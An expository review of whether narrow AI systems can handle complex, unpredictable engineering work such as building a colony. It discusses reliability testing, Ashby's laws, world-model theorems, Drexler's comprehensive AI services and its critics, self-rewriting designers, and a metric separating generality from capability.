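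It is often easier to build a narrow system for inspection than for repair. A pressure test reveals a leak whatever caused it, so a narrow device can detect faults its makers never imagined. But the right repair depends on the cause. A new seal helps if the old one was scratched, but not if the ground is shifting under the module. Tests also check only the requirements somebody thought of, so a module can pass its pressure test while the paint gives off poisonous fumes.

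### Showing that a system is reliable enough

Engineers with a low tolerance for failure need to verify that a system meets it, which takes many trials. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of n trials without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. So it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. For a project of 100 steps to succeed 99% of the time, each step needs a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, and showing that the rate is below this takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Alternatively, engineers could test whole projects, which would take 299 without a failure to show a success rate above 99%.

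These trials count only if they resemble the conditions of use. A planet can be terraformed only once, and there aren't 3,000 similar planets available for trials. This limits general-purpose and narrow systems equally. A general-purpose system could be tested on thousands of other unfamiliar projects, and a good record there would be some evidence that it copes with novelty. But a record of draining marshes and building factories wouldn't establish its failure rate at terraforming.

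Engineers commission one-off structures because they have evidence besides trials. Thórisson and colleagues describe how aircraft designers use physics to turn a task, such as carrying 300 passengers across the Atlantic in eight hours, into requirements for a design. The designers then vary the wind speed or the angle of descent in a simulation and understand what each change means. According to the paper, AI has no comparable theory of tasks, so good results on one task are hard to relate to another. For one-off work, this again favours narrow parts that engineers can analyse, though the analysis covers only influences that the designers thought to include in the simulation.

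### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked on unpredictable surroundings as part of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and formulated the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. The law concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances to keep a system in an acceptable condition. Ashby assumes that different disturbances would lead to different outcomes if the regulator always gave the same response. Under this assumption, a regulator with r responses that faces d disturbances can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below d/r.

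The proof only requires counting. Each response can turn at most one disturbance into a given outcome, so r responses can turn at most r disturbances into it. With three responses, nine disturbances will lead to at least three different outcomes. If only one of them leaves the air in a habitat breathable, the regulator needs more responses.

The assumption fails wherever one response deals with many disturbances. Closing a bulkhead door, for example, protects the next room against fire, smoke, flooding and loss of pressure. Many responses are also easy to supply, since ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 possible settings. Knowing which setting suits which disturbance is the difficult part, but a narrow system could look this up in a table if somebody had filled it in. So the law shows that unpredictable surroundings require many responses, but not that choosing among them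 requires intelligence.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, mention another theorem, in which the information a controller has about its environment limits how far it can reduce the environment's entropy, or disorder. The theorem covers only a single time step.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is much weaker than its title, which implies that no system could control a planet without a model of the planet.

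Conant and Ashby's regulator observes the state of a system and responds so as to make the outcome as predictable as possible. If it sometimes gives two responses to the same state, and these lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common one. At least one of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby count this fixed assignment of responses to states as a model.

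Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, object that the popular lesson doesn't readily follow from this, because the assignment of responses to states could be trivial. A regulator that responds to every state in the same way would qualify, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also point out in *General agents contain world models*. An outcome can also be predictable without being good, like the atmosphere in a habitat with a large hole in the wall.

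### What a system must know in order to adapt

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, prove a stronger result about systems that adapt to change. They consider a system that makes a decision and receives a score, which depends on the decision and the state of its surroundings. The surroundings consist of variables that influence one another, such as the temperature of the ground and the ice in a pipe. A shift changes these variables, for example by holding the temperature at a certain value or adding noise to it. The system is told which shift has occurred and must do nearly as well as possible, without retraining, after every such shift and every random mixture of them.

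The theorem is that, for almost all such tasks, an observer can take all the variables that influence the score and work out from the system's decisions alone which affect which others, and how strongly. The observer's findings are exact if the decisions are optimal, but if the decisions fall slightly short, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall and the observer may miss weak causal links.

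The proof relies on finding the point at which the system's answer changes. Suppose the system has to report whether a buried pipe is frozen, and it scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The observer tells it that there is a probability q that somebody has thawed the pipe, then raises q until the report changes from "frozen" to "not frozen". If the change happens at q = 0.375, both answers must be equally likely to be right there. The pipe is frozen only if it froze in the first place, with probability p, and nobody has thawed it. So 0.625 × p = 0.5, and p is 0.8. The observer repeats this with the ground held at various temperatures to learn how temperature affects freezing.

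Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To judge their risks well without experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Observation alone usually can't supply this knowledge, because records may show that two variables are correlated without showing which one causes the other. A system that learned only from records could therefore be unable to adapt to such a change, however many records it had.

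The theorem has two important gaps when applied to the Founder. First, it assumes that the decision doesn't affect the surroundings that determine the score. This is true of diagnosis but not of construction, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof. Second, it covers only shifts in variables that were there from the beginning, so it doesn't cover a new variable such as a fungus that nobody knew about.

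### Systems that act

The 2025 theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues does cover systems that influence their surroundings. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short of a perfect agent.

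An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.1 when n = 51 and about 0.01 when n = 5,001. An agent that can pursue longer sequences of sub-goals must have a more accurate model.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches goals. Suppose an airlock door jams 30% of the time, and the agent tries to close it ten times. An observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, at most r jams or more than r jams, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. The second goal is the better choice when r is 2, with a 62% chance of success, but the first is better when r is 3, with a 65% chance. An agent that switches between these two values acts as if it knew that the door jams about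 three times in ten.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violated the paper's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action needs no model of its environment.

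Other researchers have since relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average over a set of test goals. He adds that the agent's choices reveal what will happen if it takes an action, but not, in general, what would have happened if it had taken a different one. Engineers ask the second kind of question after an accident, such as whether a seal would have held if somebody had closed a valve.

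### How much of the world the model covers

These theorems are the best formal support for the view that flexible behaviour requires understanding. They don't show that flexible behaviour requires general intelligence, because the agent only needs a model of its own environment. An agent with an excellent model of one oil refinery could satisfy every assumption of the theorems and know nothing about bridges. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that don't matter to its goals.

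A system with a single goal can manage with much less knowledge of its environment. Harwood and colleagues calculate that a policy optimal for one reward function provides n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, if all environments are equally likely beforehand. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, this is 2,000 bits, whereas a full description of the environment contains almost 4 million independent probabilities. A specialist can therefore be perfect at its task while its policy carries very little information about its environment, and that information may be useless if the task changes.

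Rare events are another gap. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.007, seven times the probability itself. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the assumptions. The bound falls to 0.001 only when the agent can handle sequences of more than 2,200 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn some unlikely transitions, but in a habitat these may be the fatal ones.

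The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also excludes irreversible mistakes, such as a colony losing its air and its colonists. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* describes real tasks as usually non-ergodic, which roughly means that an early event can permanently limit what happens later. The theorems also don't account for how long the agent takes. In Cifuentes's proof for agents that can't see everything, the best strategy after the first choice is to wander at random, since the agent will eventually get where it needs to go. Cifuentes says that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. He also says that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes need not know the underlying world. For example, an agent whose goal is a normal reading on the pressure gauge may know nothing about the air.

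Competence is also measured relative to the best possible policy, so an agent with δ = 0 may still fail often. If the best policy saves the colony half the time, no AI, narrow or general, can meet a failure tolerance below 0.5. Better knowledge of the planet might raise that success rate, but Richens and colleagues warn that in some domains nobody can learn an accurate enough model in advance. An agent there would have to learn as it goes, and even a general one could learn only as fast as it can interact with its surroundings.

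### Is coping with surprises "AI-complete"?

AI researchers call a problem AI-complete if they believe that solving it takes artificial general intelligence. Proving this older conjecture would come close to settling whether complex, open-ended engineering requires general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science, each of which can be translated into any of the others. Erik Mueller wrote in a 1987 dissertation that solving any one AI-complete problem would solve them all. The usual candidates include dealing with unexpected circumstances while solving any real-world problem.

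The expert systems of the 1980s made this plausible. They applied rules that people had written for one field, and they tended to break down when something happened outside it. But machine translation was also a candidate for AI-completeness, and language models now translate well enough for many purposes without being AGI in Hein and Baxter's sense. Perhaps translation was never AI-complete, or perhaps only flawless translation is. A claim that a task is AI-complete, like a claim about its difficulty, needs to specify how much error is acceptable.

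A proof would first need an exact definition of the problems, including what counts as an unexpected circumstance and how often the system may fail. Unexpected circumstances are hard to define because listing them makes them expected. One could instead define a process that generates such circumstances and hide it from the system's builders.

The proof would then have to show that one can translate every other problem in the class into a problem of coping with surprises. The translation would have to be quick and mechanical, since otherwise it might itself require intelligence. Roman Yampolskiy similarly calls a problem AI-complete if humans can solve it and a fast algorithm can convert any other AI problem into it. In Hernández-Orallo's notion of coverage, by contrast, the same policy has to work for both tasks without translation.

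Even this wouldn't show that narrow AI must fail. A completeness proof shows that a solution to one problem would solve the others, but not that any of them is hard. Computer scientists have known about NP-complete problems since the 1970s and still can't prove that no fast algorithm solves them. The conjecture's supporters would likewise have to prove that no feasible collection of specialised programs can do the job. If the translation did exist, a narrow machine built only to handle surprises could serve as a general one, because simple converters would let it solve every other problem in the class.

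### When surprises are costly

The two conditions make a stronger case together than separately. A strict tolerance requires a system to handle many rare kinds of trouble, and in unpredictable surroundings nobody can write the full list. Let u be the share of trials that bring something nobody provided for, and s the share of these surprises that the system gets through anyway. If it handles everything else perfectly, its failure rate is u(1 − s), and the project is acceptable if:

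u(1 − s) ≤ ε

If surprises occur in 2% of trials and the system may fail in at most 0.1% of trials, it has to handle at least 95% of the surprises. If it may fail in 2% of trials, it could fail at every surprise and still pass.

Engineers can sometimes estimate u without knowing what the surprises will be. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next event is of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of events recorded. If a plant has logged 10,000 faults and 50 kinds occurred only once, the next fault has about a 0.5% chance of being a new kind. The method assumes that the future resembles the log, so it is useful for estimating u for the plant's next year but nearly useless for estimating it on another planet.

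General ability is one way to raise s, but making surprises rarer can also satisfy the inequality. Engineers using narrow AI can try to do this by controlling the environment, which is feasible when they can enclose the work and decide what enters, as they do for the circuit-board line. A colony could also use modules built and tested in a factory on Earth, but preparing the ground and assembling the modules would still happen in the open, and a sealed habitat can produce surprises of its own. Engineers can't control the environment before terraforming begins, because bringing it under control is the purpose of the project.

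Redundancy is a second option. If a pump has a 1% chance of failing during a mission and any one pump is enough, three independent pumps all fail in one mission in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that stops all three at once, they all fail in about one mission in 1,000. Unforeseen problems often have such shared causes; three identical pumps, for example, will clog on the same unfamiliar dust. Pumps of different designs are safer, as long as the designers didn't all overlook the same thing. Redundancy isn't possible for something that can't be duplicated, such as a planet.

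A system can also stop safely when it meets something it doesn't recognise, provided it notices the problem in time and nothing gets worse while it waits. A machine tool can switch off, but a habitat's air supply can't stop for long, and a half-altered atmosphere may go on changing after the machines have stopped. Stopping also leaves the work unfinished, so it is a good answer only if the low tolerance for failure applies to disasters rather than to every failure to finish.

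The remaining option is to ask a human for help. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that has to either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If it would succeed at the repair 70% of the time and reach an engineer 90% of the time, it should look for the engineer. Richens and colleagues count reporting the fault as a success, which assumes that the engineer can fix the machine. The robot also has to estimate its own chances accurately, which is hard with a fault it has never seen. A simple rule, such as calling for help whenever a fault isn't on a list of known faults, works when the fault looks unfamiliar but fails when a new fault looks like a known one.

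Human help works if enough people can arrive before the damage is done. Suppose 1,000 machines each need help once in 100 hours, and each call takes half an hour. That makes ten calls an hour, enough to keep five engineers constantly busy. A factory can easily arrange this. At Alpha Centauri, an answer from Earth takes more than eight years, so the help would have to come from adults already living in the colony.

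Choosing this last option also means conceding part of the argument, because the engineer then supplies the general intelligence, even though narrow AI may have done nearly all of the work. A Founder that arrives without any adults can't use this option, because no engineer would be available.

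## Theory: whether specialised systems can share out the work

An engineer facing an unfamiliar fault doesn't have to know everything. If the pump is sound but the liquid in it has turned to jelly, she can ring a chemist. Specialised AI systems might likewise pass work to one another, and to a system that builds a new specialist when none of the existing ones will do. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea, which he called comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

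### Services that develop services

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a bounded task, such as translating a text or steering a car, that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person or another program. A high-level service uses lower-level ones, much as a building firm uses subcontractors, and some services only coordinate others.

Drexler's scheme depends on services that develop new services. He holds that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He assigns this ability to a group of separate systems, rather than to the single self-teaching agent that people usually imagine. These systems find out what a client wants, design and train a system to provide it, test the result and improve it in use. The finished product, such as a program that designs aircraft, need not be able to learn or to train other programs.

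This separation has practical advantages. Engineers can test a stable product thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Developers can also pool the experience of many copies, so each self-driving car benefits from what the whole fleet encountered on the road. Pooling helps much less with one-off work, such as building a single planetary colony, because there are no other copies to learn from.

Each of Drexler's services performs a narrow task, but some draw on broad knowledge to do it. Translation, for example, only turns one text into another, yet he expects a translator to do better with deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering. A collection of such services could therefore contain an enormous amount of general knowledge.

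Drexler points to human organisations, which achieve things that no individual could, as evidence that specialists can do difficult work together. He observes that fields such as organic chemistry and financial management depend so little on each other that different people can learn them in parallel. He also cites a translation system from 2017 in which one component chooses a few small networks, called "experts", from a pool of thousands and passes them fragments of sentences. The experts specialised during training, although nobody had assigned them subjects.

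The comparison with organisations is weaker than it looks, because every department consists of people, who can respond to problems outside their own jobs. An accountant who smells gas in the corridor, for example, will raise the alarm. A corporation staffed by programs that do only their own jobs would be a new kind of organisation, so the success of human firms is weak evidence that it would work.

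### How services would design a chemical plant

Drexler mentions chemical processing only in passing, but he describes a general procedure for engineering design. For a fertiliser plant, it would go roughly as follows.

The client explains in ordinary language what the plant should make, and a conversational program turns this into an informal concept. A second program translates the concept into technical specifications, such as limits on pressure, cost and emissions, and the client can revise these as the project develops. In the central step, services repeatedly propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications. A shared library stores good designs for later use.

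In practice, Drexler expects a finer division, because designing integrated circuits, designing organic syntheses and combining unlike subsystems all require different methods. The plant would therefore need separate design services for the reactor, the pipes, the control electronics and the overall layout. He also recommends competing proposals and independent critics to find faults. Construction would need many more services, to order steel, pour foundations and inspect welds. Once the plant is running, its records help to improve the services that designed it.

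Something also has to match each task to the right service. Deep-learning systems often represent images, sentences or molecules as long lists of numbers. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar things lie close together. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services in the same way, so that a program can find the service nearest to a task. Each service then covers a region of the space, and a gap between regions represents a service that nobody has developed yet.

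The method works only if nearby tasks have similar solutions, and Hernández-Orallo warned that tasks with very similar descriptions can need very different policies. For example, oxygen and nitrogen pipes may look almost the same on a drawing, but a trace of oil that is harmless in a nitrogen pipe can start a fire in an oxygen pipe. A matching program that had not learned this difference could send the job to the wrong specialist without detecting any gap.

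If the reactor's catalyst kept clogging and no existing service could predict when, the development services would collect samples, train a new predictor, test it on fresh samples and add it to the collection. The scheme can therefore deal with tasks that nobody listed at the start. But someone or something must first recognise the clogging as a separate problem and specify what would count as a solution. Drexler associates services that develop other services with longer initial delays and greater demands on how the task is specified.

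### What division saves

In theory, dividing a task can shorten the search for a program that solves it. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo considers a task made of two consecutive parts, with a signal that shows whether the system is doing well on each. If the parts need programs of L₁ and L₂ bits, separate blind searches try about 2^L₁ + 2^L₂ programs in the worst case, while a single search for the combined program tries about 2^(L₁ + L₂).

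A four-dial bicycle lock illustrates the same principle. It has 10,000 combinations, but a thief who heard a click whenever a dial reached the right digit would need to try at most 40 positions.

If each program is 20 bits long, separate searches try about 2 million programs and a joint search about 1 trillion, or 524,288 times as many. The saving shrinks when the conditions are less favourable. The table gives the approximate number of programs to try, leaving out the time it takes to run and check them:

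| Situation | Programs to try |
|---|---|
| Parts of 20 and 20 bits, with separate feedback | 2.1 million |
| The same, but 1,000 programs pass the first part's test and each needs its own search for the second part | 1.05 billion |
| Parts of 35 and 5 bits, with separate feedback | 34 billion |
| Parts of 20 and 20 bits, with feedback only on the whole | 1.1 trillion |

The second row shows the effect of interactions. Suppose 1,000 reactor designs meet the reactor's specification, but each produces different impurities. The searcher may have to design new purification equipment for each one before finding a pair that works. Engineers avoid this by fixing the interface in advance, for example by setting a limit for every impurity in the stream that leaves the reactor. Any reactor that meets the standard will then work with any purification unit built for that standard.

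But a fixed interface excludes some good designs. A plant can save fuel by using the reactor's waste heat in the purification stage, which makes each stage depend on the other. Designers who want the saving must consider the two stages at least partly together and give up some of the advantage of dividing the work.

To save work by dividing a system, engineers must also know which parts to divide it into. Twenty components can be sorted into two groups in 524,287 ways. If nobody knows which division is right, and testing each one requires another search through 2 million programs, the total is again 1.1 trillion, so dividing the system saves nothing. Real engineers begin with a good idea of where a plant divides into parts, because they have seen other plants. They have less experience to guide them when a project is unlike any earlier one.

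This arithmetic is a reason to divide the problem into parts, but not a reason to give each part to a separate system. Hernández-Orallo describes a single policy that first identifies the parts and then searches for a solution to each. A general-purpose system can do this by itself, as people do when they finish one part of a job before starting the next. Using separate specialists needs some further justification, such as lower cost or easier testing.

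### Who divides the work

Someone or something has to identify the parts of a task, and critics of Drexler's scheme doubt that bounded services could do it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, but he doubts that they could compete with a unified system in the long run.

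In his view, many complex tasks don't separate cleanly. His example is writing the essay in which he makes this objection. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on much other knowledge and changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how several services could share the understanding of an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that writes essays. The chief designer of a plant may have a similar sense of the whole, and know, for example, that a stiff valve will annoy the night shift, who will then leave it open.

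Ngo accepts that a system can have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does and how it connects to the others. Systems that learned their own internal steps already did better than systems with human-designed steps on the fairly simple tasks of 2019. He adds that if a part does not need a specific, known task, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service. The translation system that Drexler cites supports Ngo on this point, because training, not a designer, divided the work among its experts.

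Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services needed similar faculties, uniting them in one system would probably be more efficient, and more efficient still if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Such a system would be an AGI. In Drexler's report, separate services could instead share a component, such as one that applies physical principles. Which arrangement is more efficient depends on how much the tasks overlap or, in Hernández-Orallo's terms, how far one covers another.

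Even with a full set of good services, an overseer must combine them for each new job. Ngo thinks it would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time on each job to carry out and monitor a long plan. Drexler expects much less of it, treating management as another speciality that overlaps only a little with the knowledge of the chemists and accountants whom the manager coordinates.

This is plausible while the plan is working, but an overseer is most useful when the work has been divided wrongly. A compressor and a pipe can each pass their own tests and still vibrate until they break once connected, because the compressor's pulses match the pipe's natural frequency. A simulation of the whole plant will reveal the problem if it includes vibration. Somebody must then decide whether to change the compressor, the pipe or the supports, and none of the services that designed them is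 responsible for that decision.

Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one. But someone or something has to decide how to divide the overseer. That work can also be divided, and so on through several levels, but the process has to end with either a fixed division that is good enough for the project or a person or machine that can revise the division when it fails.

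Drexler answers objections of this kind by arguing that a single AGI would have to do the same work, since it too must interpret the client's wishes, propose designs and test them: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." He is right that a single AGI doesn't avoid the work, but it may do it better because it can redraw the boundaries between subtasks as it goes, whereas separate services need a new common interface to do so.

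Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had earlier argued against a related idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI gives information and leaves the decisions to people, while an agent AI acts. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools economically, because waiting for a human decision is slow and expensive. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time. In the fertiliser plant, a system that decides for itself which catalyst to test next may learn more from a hundred tests than one that is given the results of a hundred tests chosen by somebody else.

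Drexler accepts agents as useful products, so this argument doesn't refute his scheme, but it does raise doubts about the role he gives people. He concedes that machines will take over decisions where speed matters, but expects people to keep control of high-level strategy by choosing among options that AI systems prepare. That works for a plant whose owners have time to meet and decide. But an agent need not be general. A chess program chooses its own moves and decides which lines to examine, yet it can't design a reactor.

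### Whether the collection is generally intelligent

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides (Drexler, 2019), equates automated service development with general intelligence, so a collection that creates new specialists on demand counts as generally intelligent. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference series of the effective altruism movement, Drexler called the collection a general kind of artificial intelligence but said that it was not inherently an agent. He argues that general intelligence can consist of many bounded systems working together, which is poor support for the view that complex engineering needs no general intelligence.

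The collection would also meet Hein and Baxter's definition of AGI if it performs well enough and one counts it as a single AI. Ngo might accept that it is generally intelligent but deny that it still consists of bounded services, since the overseer would have to be much more than a bounded service. François Chollet's definition of intelligence is harder to satisfy because it concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. A collection that needed a million examples for every new specialist could eventually do almost everything and still not count as very intelligent.

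For an engineer, how quickly the collection can develop new specialists matters more than whether it is called general. If it takes three weeks to develop a service, it is general for problems that can wait that long, but for more urgent ones it can use only the services it already has. It may also depend on human developers, in which case one must decide whether they count as part of the collection. In 2019 Drexler expected AI research to rely on human insight for some time, especially to devise new methods and to define what automated searches should cover.

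Drexler argues that AI will eventually take over this work as well. He assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks step by step. The tasks of AI research are human tasks, so AI can take them over too, including the development of new services. The conclusion follows, but a sceptic who thinks that no machine will cope with unlisted engineering problems would reject the assumption. Drexler acknowledges that one can reject the model as infeasible. He claims only that a truly comprehensive collection of AI services would include any service a single AGI could offer, which is true by definition.

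### A single designer that rewrites itself

An alternative to a collection of specialised systems is a single machine that improves its own ability to design. *Can Machines Design?* (Hein and Condat, 2018) proposes such a machine, called the design Gödel machine. It extends the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003.

A Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. The proof searcher looks for a proof that rewriting the machine's code in a particular way would lead to a higher expected reward than leaving the code alone and searching further. If it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. In Hein and Condat's version, the initial program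 generates designs, and a rewrite can change how it generates them. For example, a machine that designs reactors by adjusting old ones could switch to combining parts from several, if it first proved that switching would lead to a higher expected reward.

The proof requirement protects the machine from changes that only look good, but it is also the main reason the idea has remained theoretical. A proof needs exact premises, and nobody has axioms that completely describe a fertiliser plant, with its corroding pipes and tired operators, let alone a planet. If the axioms are wrong, the machine can prove that a change is an improvement and then perform worse after making it.

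The search for proofs is also extremely slow, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Many useful changes may have no proof at all. Engineers usually adopt a new design method because it has worked well in trials, which is evidence but not proof. Löb's theorem also implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This makes it hard for a machine that relies on proofs to justify handing control to a successor that relies on the same kind of proof.

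Researchers who want working self-modification have therefore replaced proofs with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code and then tests the new version on programming problems. Testing makes self-modification practical but gives up the guarantee a proof would provide, since a version that does well on the tests may do badly elsewhere.

In this respect, the single designer has become more like Drexler's collection, where new systems must also pass tests before anyone uses them. Drexler sees little reason for a system to modify itself. A separate development service can use data from many users to build an improved version while the old one keeps running. The plant's owners can then compare the two and keep the old version if it works better.

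### Specialisation as a goal

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 position paper by Judah Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives further reasons for preferring specialists. The first is that humans are specialists too. Evolution equipped us to survive in the physical world, so we find walking easy and chess hard. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers beat him. According to the paper, people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

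The paper reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected to this view in December 2025, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

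Both claims can be true, but neither settles the engineering question. A colony's builder needs to be able to deal with the problems that colonies have, not every computable problem. Human engineers have often learned to solve problems they did not evolve to solve, such as keeping a submarine's air breathable.

The argument about resources is more relevant. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few should do better at them. Goldfeder and colleagues add that training a system on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as a specialist that achieved dramatic gains. They think a system that had to fold both proteins and laundry would be very unlikely to fold proteins as well as a specialist.

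But an engineering project involves a finite number of tasks at any one time, and many of them involve the same physics. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when they have a common structure. Knowledge of heat flow is useful for reactors, pipes and living quarters, so a system that learns it once may need fewer resources than three specialists that each learn it. AlphaFold shows how well a specialist can do on a task that scientists had already defined, but it provides little evidence about who should define the tasks.

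The paper's own goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task they can do and to learn useful tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues measure it by the speed of learning new skills. They say their definition resembles Chollet's, except that they refuse to call the ability general. The goal is therefore not a fixed set of specialists, and a system that met it would not be a narrow AI. For demanding work, they recommend building the strongest available specialists and, where necessary, combining them into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". On a project that nobody has attempted before, engineering that coordination is a large part of the work.

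### Small models for routine work

When Drexler wrote, most AI systems were specialised, and he expected broad ability to come from combining them. Large language models have partly reversed this order. One model can now translate a contract, write a program and explain a wiring diagram, and developers can use it to produce specialised systems.

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA suggest sharing out an AI agent's work among small, specialised models. An agent typically calls a language model many times during a job, and they argue that most of these calls are narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format. A small model can handle such calls well enough and at much lower cost. They propose recording an agent's calls, grouping similar ones, training a small model on each group, and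 repeating the process as new data comes in. The agent can still use a large model for broad reasoning or open conversation.

If a small model costs a tenth as much per call as a large one and can handle nine in ten calls, the total cost falls to 19% of what it would be using only the large model. Belcak and colleagues also consider two objections to their view. A large model may always understand language better, even on narrow tasks. It may also be cheaper to run than its size suggests, because a central provider can keep its machines busy with requests from many customers, while a machine running a specialised model may stand idle for much of the day.

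For open-ended engineering, the more serious difficulty is recognising which calls are routine. The records contain only tasks that have already occurred, so small models trained on them cover a growing but never complete list of tasks. An unfamiliar problem has to go to the large model or to a person, but, as with a list of known faults, one that looks routine may be sent to a small model instead. The cheaper system is therefore only as safe as whatever decides where each call goes.

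## Measurement: generality and ability in people, animals and machines

Choosing the right system for a job requires knowing beforehand which systems can do it. For a familiar job, past results on similar jobs are usually enough. For an unfamiliar job, a measure of general ability that doesn't depend on particular tasks would help, if it predicts success on tasks the system has never encountered.

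### Success up to a level of difficulty

The term "general intelligence" conflates the difficulty of the problems someone can solve with how consistently they solve easier ones. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure the two separately in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call an agent fully general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low. An assistant that can do a wide range of simple things, and nothing harder, would be general but not very intelligent.

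The method begins with a curve. One gives the agent tasks of known difficulty h and plots its success rate, ψ(h), at each level. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 5, and the average difficulty of its successes is 2.5. No agent with the same capability can have a lower average. Spread, S, measures how far an agent departs from this ideal, and generality, Γ, is the reciprocal of spread:

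Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

Suppose that several machines diagnose faults in a pumping station. The faults range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10, and at every level half are electrical and half mechanical. All the machines get 50% of the faults right, so an average score can't separate them:

| What the machine diagnoses | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
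|---|---|---|---|
| Every fault up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% of faults up to difficulty 5, 10% above | 5 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| Every electrical fault, no mechanical ones | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Every fault above difficulty 5, none below | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

The last column rescales generality so that one can compare tests with different ranges of difficulty. It is 0 for an agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. (The published formula takes the square root of a negative number for any agent more general than this, so one has to take the root of the absolute value and then restore the sign.)

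The calculation identifies the electrical specialist without using any information about which faults are electrical. But a machine that works on both kinds of fault and fails half the time at random would have the same curve. The result also depends on how difficulty is related to subject matter. If all the electrical faults were easier than 5 and all the mechanical ones harder, the electrical specialist would count as fully general. A high generality score doesn't guarantee reliability, since the machine that scores 0.89 misses one easy fault in ten.

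If a fully general agent solves one task, it also solves every easier one. An engineer could therefore test it on a few hard tasks and infer that it can do many easier ones, as long as someone could tell how difficult each task was.

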